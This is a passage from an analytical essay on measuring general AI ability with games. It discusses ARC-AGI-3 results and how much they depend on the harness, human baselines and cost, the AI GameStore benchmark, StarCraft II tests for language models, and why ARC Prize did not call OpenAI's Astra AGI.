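TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the top right of this table. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. A model with its reasoning turned off presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game may explain much of the gain. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, perhaps because the model was using it to work out again what it had already worked out earlier in the game.

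Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's score relied on heavy prompt optimisation. This would be a serious objection if the Provider Adapter gave hints about the games, as the Duke harness did. But according to ARC Prize, the adapter only manages memory, and OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its programming assistant.

If the chess champion had to leave the room after every move, forget everything, and return with only a note to herself, her results would depend heavily on how well she wrote notes. This is a real skill, and it may be fair to compare models on it, but the people who took ARC Prize's test kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer harness for comparing models with people. Comparing Astra with earlier models requires the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared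 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

### How people compare

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed, so "humans score 100%" doesn't mean that a typical person completes every game. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level also excludes people who gave up on it, so it is better than the typical person's performance.

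In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to complete the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra needed little experience of each game, which is the kind of evidence Chollet had asked for. But the measure does not account for other resources, such as money, or for what a model learned before the test. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The designers made the games unlike existing ones to limit the benefit of earlier training, but nobody can rule out that a developer had trained its model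 on games made to resemble those in the test.

ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although its prompt never mentioned ARC or gave the codes. For ARC-AGI-3, the most relevant evidence is Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which The Decoder describes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

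Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that it doesn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be right, and only Anthropic knows what its training data contained. The same caution applies to Astra's score, though ARC Prize tried to make the private games different from the public ones that developers could study.

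The games may also have measured skills other than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five of the public games as short strings of text, so that players don't have to interpret a grid. On these versions, people lost the efficiency advantage they had shown on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that some of the early gap came from seeing and spatial reasoning, although the text versions could not keep all the logic of the originals. The Duke result is evidence against this, since a model that couldn't read the grid could hardly have reached 97.1% on any game.

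### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes in *GPT-6 Astra*, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and called it “a meaningful step change”.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions. A move always has the same effect in the same situation, and someone has made sure that a solution exists. None of this is guaranteed when running a shop or a research project.

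This seems right, and it isn't just a case of raising the standard after a system has met it. The test covers one kind of learning in one format, which is only part of a definition that includes every human skill. Failing the test would have been good evidence that a system wasn't an AGI, but passing it removes only that reason for doubt.

### Popular games rebuilt as tests

One way to broaden such a test is to use the games people play. Ying, Truong and colleagues argue in *AI GAMESTORE* (2026) that the best sample of human abilities is the space of all games people could invent and enjoy, which they call the "Multiverse of Human Games". People design games as small versions of real activities, such as planning, fighting, trading or guessing what someone else intends. Play also seems to prepare children and young animals for later life. A system that could learn any such game as well as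 a typical person in the same time would therefore need most of the abilities people use elsewhere.

The idea resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but Ying and colleagues would weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, which gives most of the weight to games nobody would want to play.

The researchers began with about 7,500 entries from Apple's charts in 15 countries and 500 games from the online shop Steam. They kept popular, well-rated games that a player could learn in a few minutes and that a program could score. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This produced 100 games, each of which took about half an hour to make.

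The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second, gave the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for its key presses for the next second.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored a little over 8% of the human median. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10–30% of the human level. They did worst where a player had to remember things, plan ahead or discover hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying a pour that the game didn't allow. Scores were about as low in games that required little timing, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap.

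The overall figure depends partly on the kind of average. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which keeps a few very high scores from dominating but gives near-failures a lot of weight. Suppose a model scores 1% on 35 games and 20% on the other 65. Its ordinary average is about 13% and its geometric mean is 7%, both far below human performance.

The more important objection is that these 100 games represent the multiverse poorly. All use a keyboard and last two minutes, so they hardly test long-term planning or memory. Strategy games are under-represented, and StarCraft II itself would have failed the requirement that a game be reasonably playable within a few minutes. Only one of the games depends mainly on social reasoning. Ying and colleagues acknowledge most of this and plan to add longer and more varied games. But their argument is about all human games, and it doesn't show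 that a sample of quick phone games measures what the full set would.

The seven models' ranking on the games closely matched their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from other tests. Ying and colleagues take this as early evidence that the games measure general ability, though the evidence is weak with only seven models. The close match also means that the games added little to what was already known about which model was best, but they did add a comparison with people, which the index doesn't provide.

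All seven models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, and the harness affects scores here too. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% with the usual harness, while Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The newer model may account for some of that difference. A gap of this kind in early 2026 is therefore poor evidence that one existed in November, after the best ARC-AGI-3 score had risen from under 1% to 100%.

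### StarCraft II again

Language models have also been tested on StarCraft II, under conditions very different from AlphaStar's. *Orak* (2025), a collection of video game tests, gives the model a short text summary of the player's resources, buildings and units, what the player knows of the enemy, and the time. The game pauses until the model replies with its next actions. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, mostly repeated simple actions such as scouting and mining, and won no matches. GPT-4o did better and planned more sensibly. Models that reflected on their past play but had no planning step did worse than models that did neither.

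*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes an interface closer to the full game. It supports all three races, detailed orders to units, and matches between two programs. Earlier interfaces for language models lacked at least one of these. To keep the text manageable, the new interface groups similar units and lists units by how close they are to each other.

Neither test shows how a language model would rank among people. AlphaStar played its Battle.net opponents in real time, whereas *Orak* pauses the game while the model decides what to do, and *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* covers contests between programs. A language model that wins with the game paused can plan a match from a written report. That is an interesting ability for a system that wasn't built to play StarCraft, but the task is much easier than the one AlphaStar completed in 2019.

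Speed is the obvious obstacle. In AI GameStore, models took at least 20 minutes to make 120 decisions, or at least ten seconds each. At ten seconds per decision, a model could reply 60 times in a ten-minute match of StarCraft II, while AlphaStar's limit allowed it up to 2,640 actions. Each reply could contain several orders, but a battle might be over before the next reply arrived. One solution is to let the language model choose the strategy and leave the details to a faster program. *JEV-Star* (2026) pursues fast, cheap control of this kind. If such a combination reached Grandmaster level, it would be hard to tell how much the general-purpose model had contributed.

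### Long games

ARC Prize's games take people minutes, but models have also finished games that take many hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness that gave it only images of the screen, completed Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game in which the player trains creatures and explores a large map. Sol also won at Slay the Spire, a card game, using the computer much as a person would.

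The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI took the contrast as a sign that something was wrong with the harness, and its experiment largely supports this. But the games also differ in how much has been written about them. Guides cover every part of Pokémon FireRed, so training data from the internet probably includes instructions for finishing it. A new game is a better test of learning. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Even there, much of the training text about the first game probably helped, as knowing that game would help a human player.

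### Who can claim these results

Critics of game research can see these results as a vindication. AlphaStar couldn't take a sensible turn in s5i5, and the models that can take one got most of their breadth from predicting text. That should not have been possible if broad ability required mastering StarCraft II first.

That argument counts against mastery of single games but not against games in general. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose everything they train on, and game-like environments are an obvious way to train a model to explore and plan. A model not built for ARC-AGI-3 could still have played thousands of invented games in training. If the suspicion about Opus 5 is correct, this training helped more with familiar kinds of puzzle than with new ones, as Chollet would have predicted.

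Defenders of games can reply that researchers still use them to test how general a model is. A game gives a model an unfamiliar task, records every action exactly, and lets people attempt the same task. ARC-AGI-3 also revealed a weakness that other tests had missed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026, when their developers were already selling such models as capable assistants. The harness accounted for part of the weakness, but Astra's gain over Sol with the Standard harness shows that the models also improved.

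This is a good defence of games as measures, but of a different kind of measure from AlphaStar's rank. It depends on the player having no chance to practise, which Togelius recommended in 2016 and a StarCraft II ladder can't provide. Such a test can also stop being useful quickly. Models went from being almost unable to play ARC-AGI-3 to almost perfect scores in six months, and now that several score above 97%, the test can't show much about which of them is more general. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether a system can improve itself, neither of which has a winning position.
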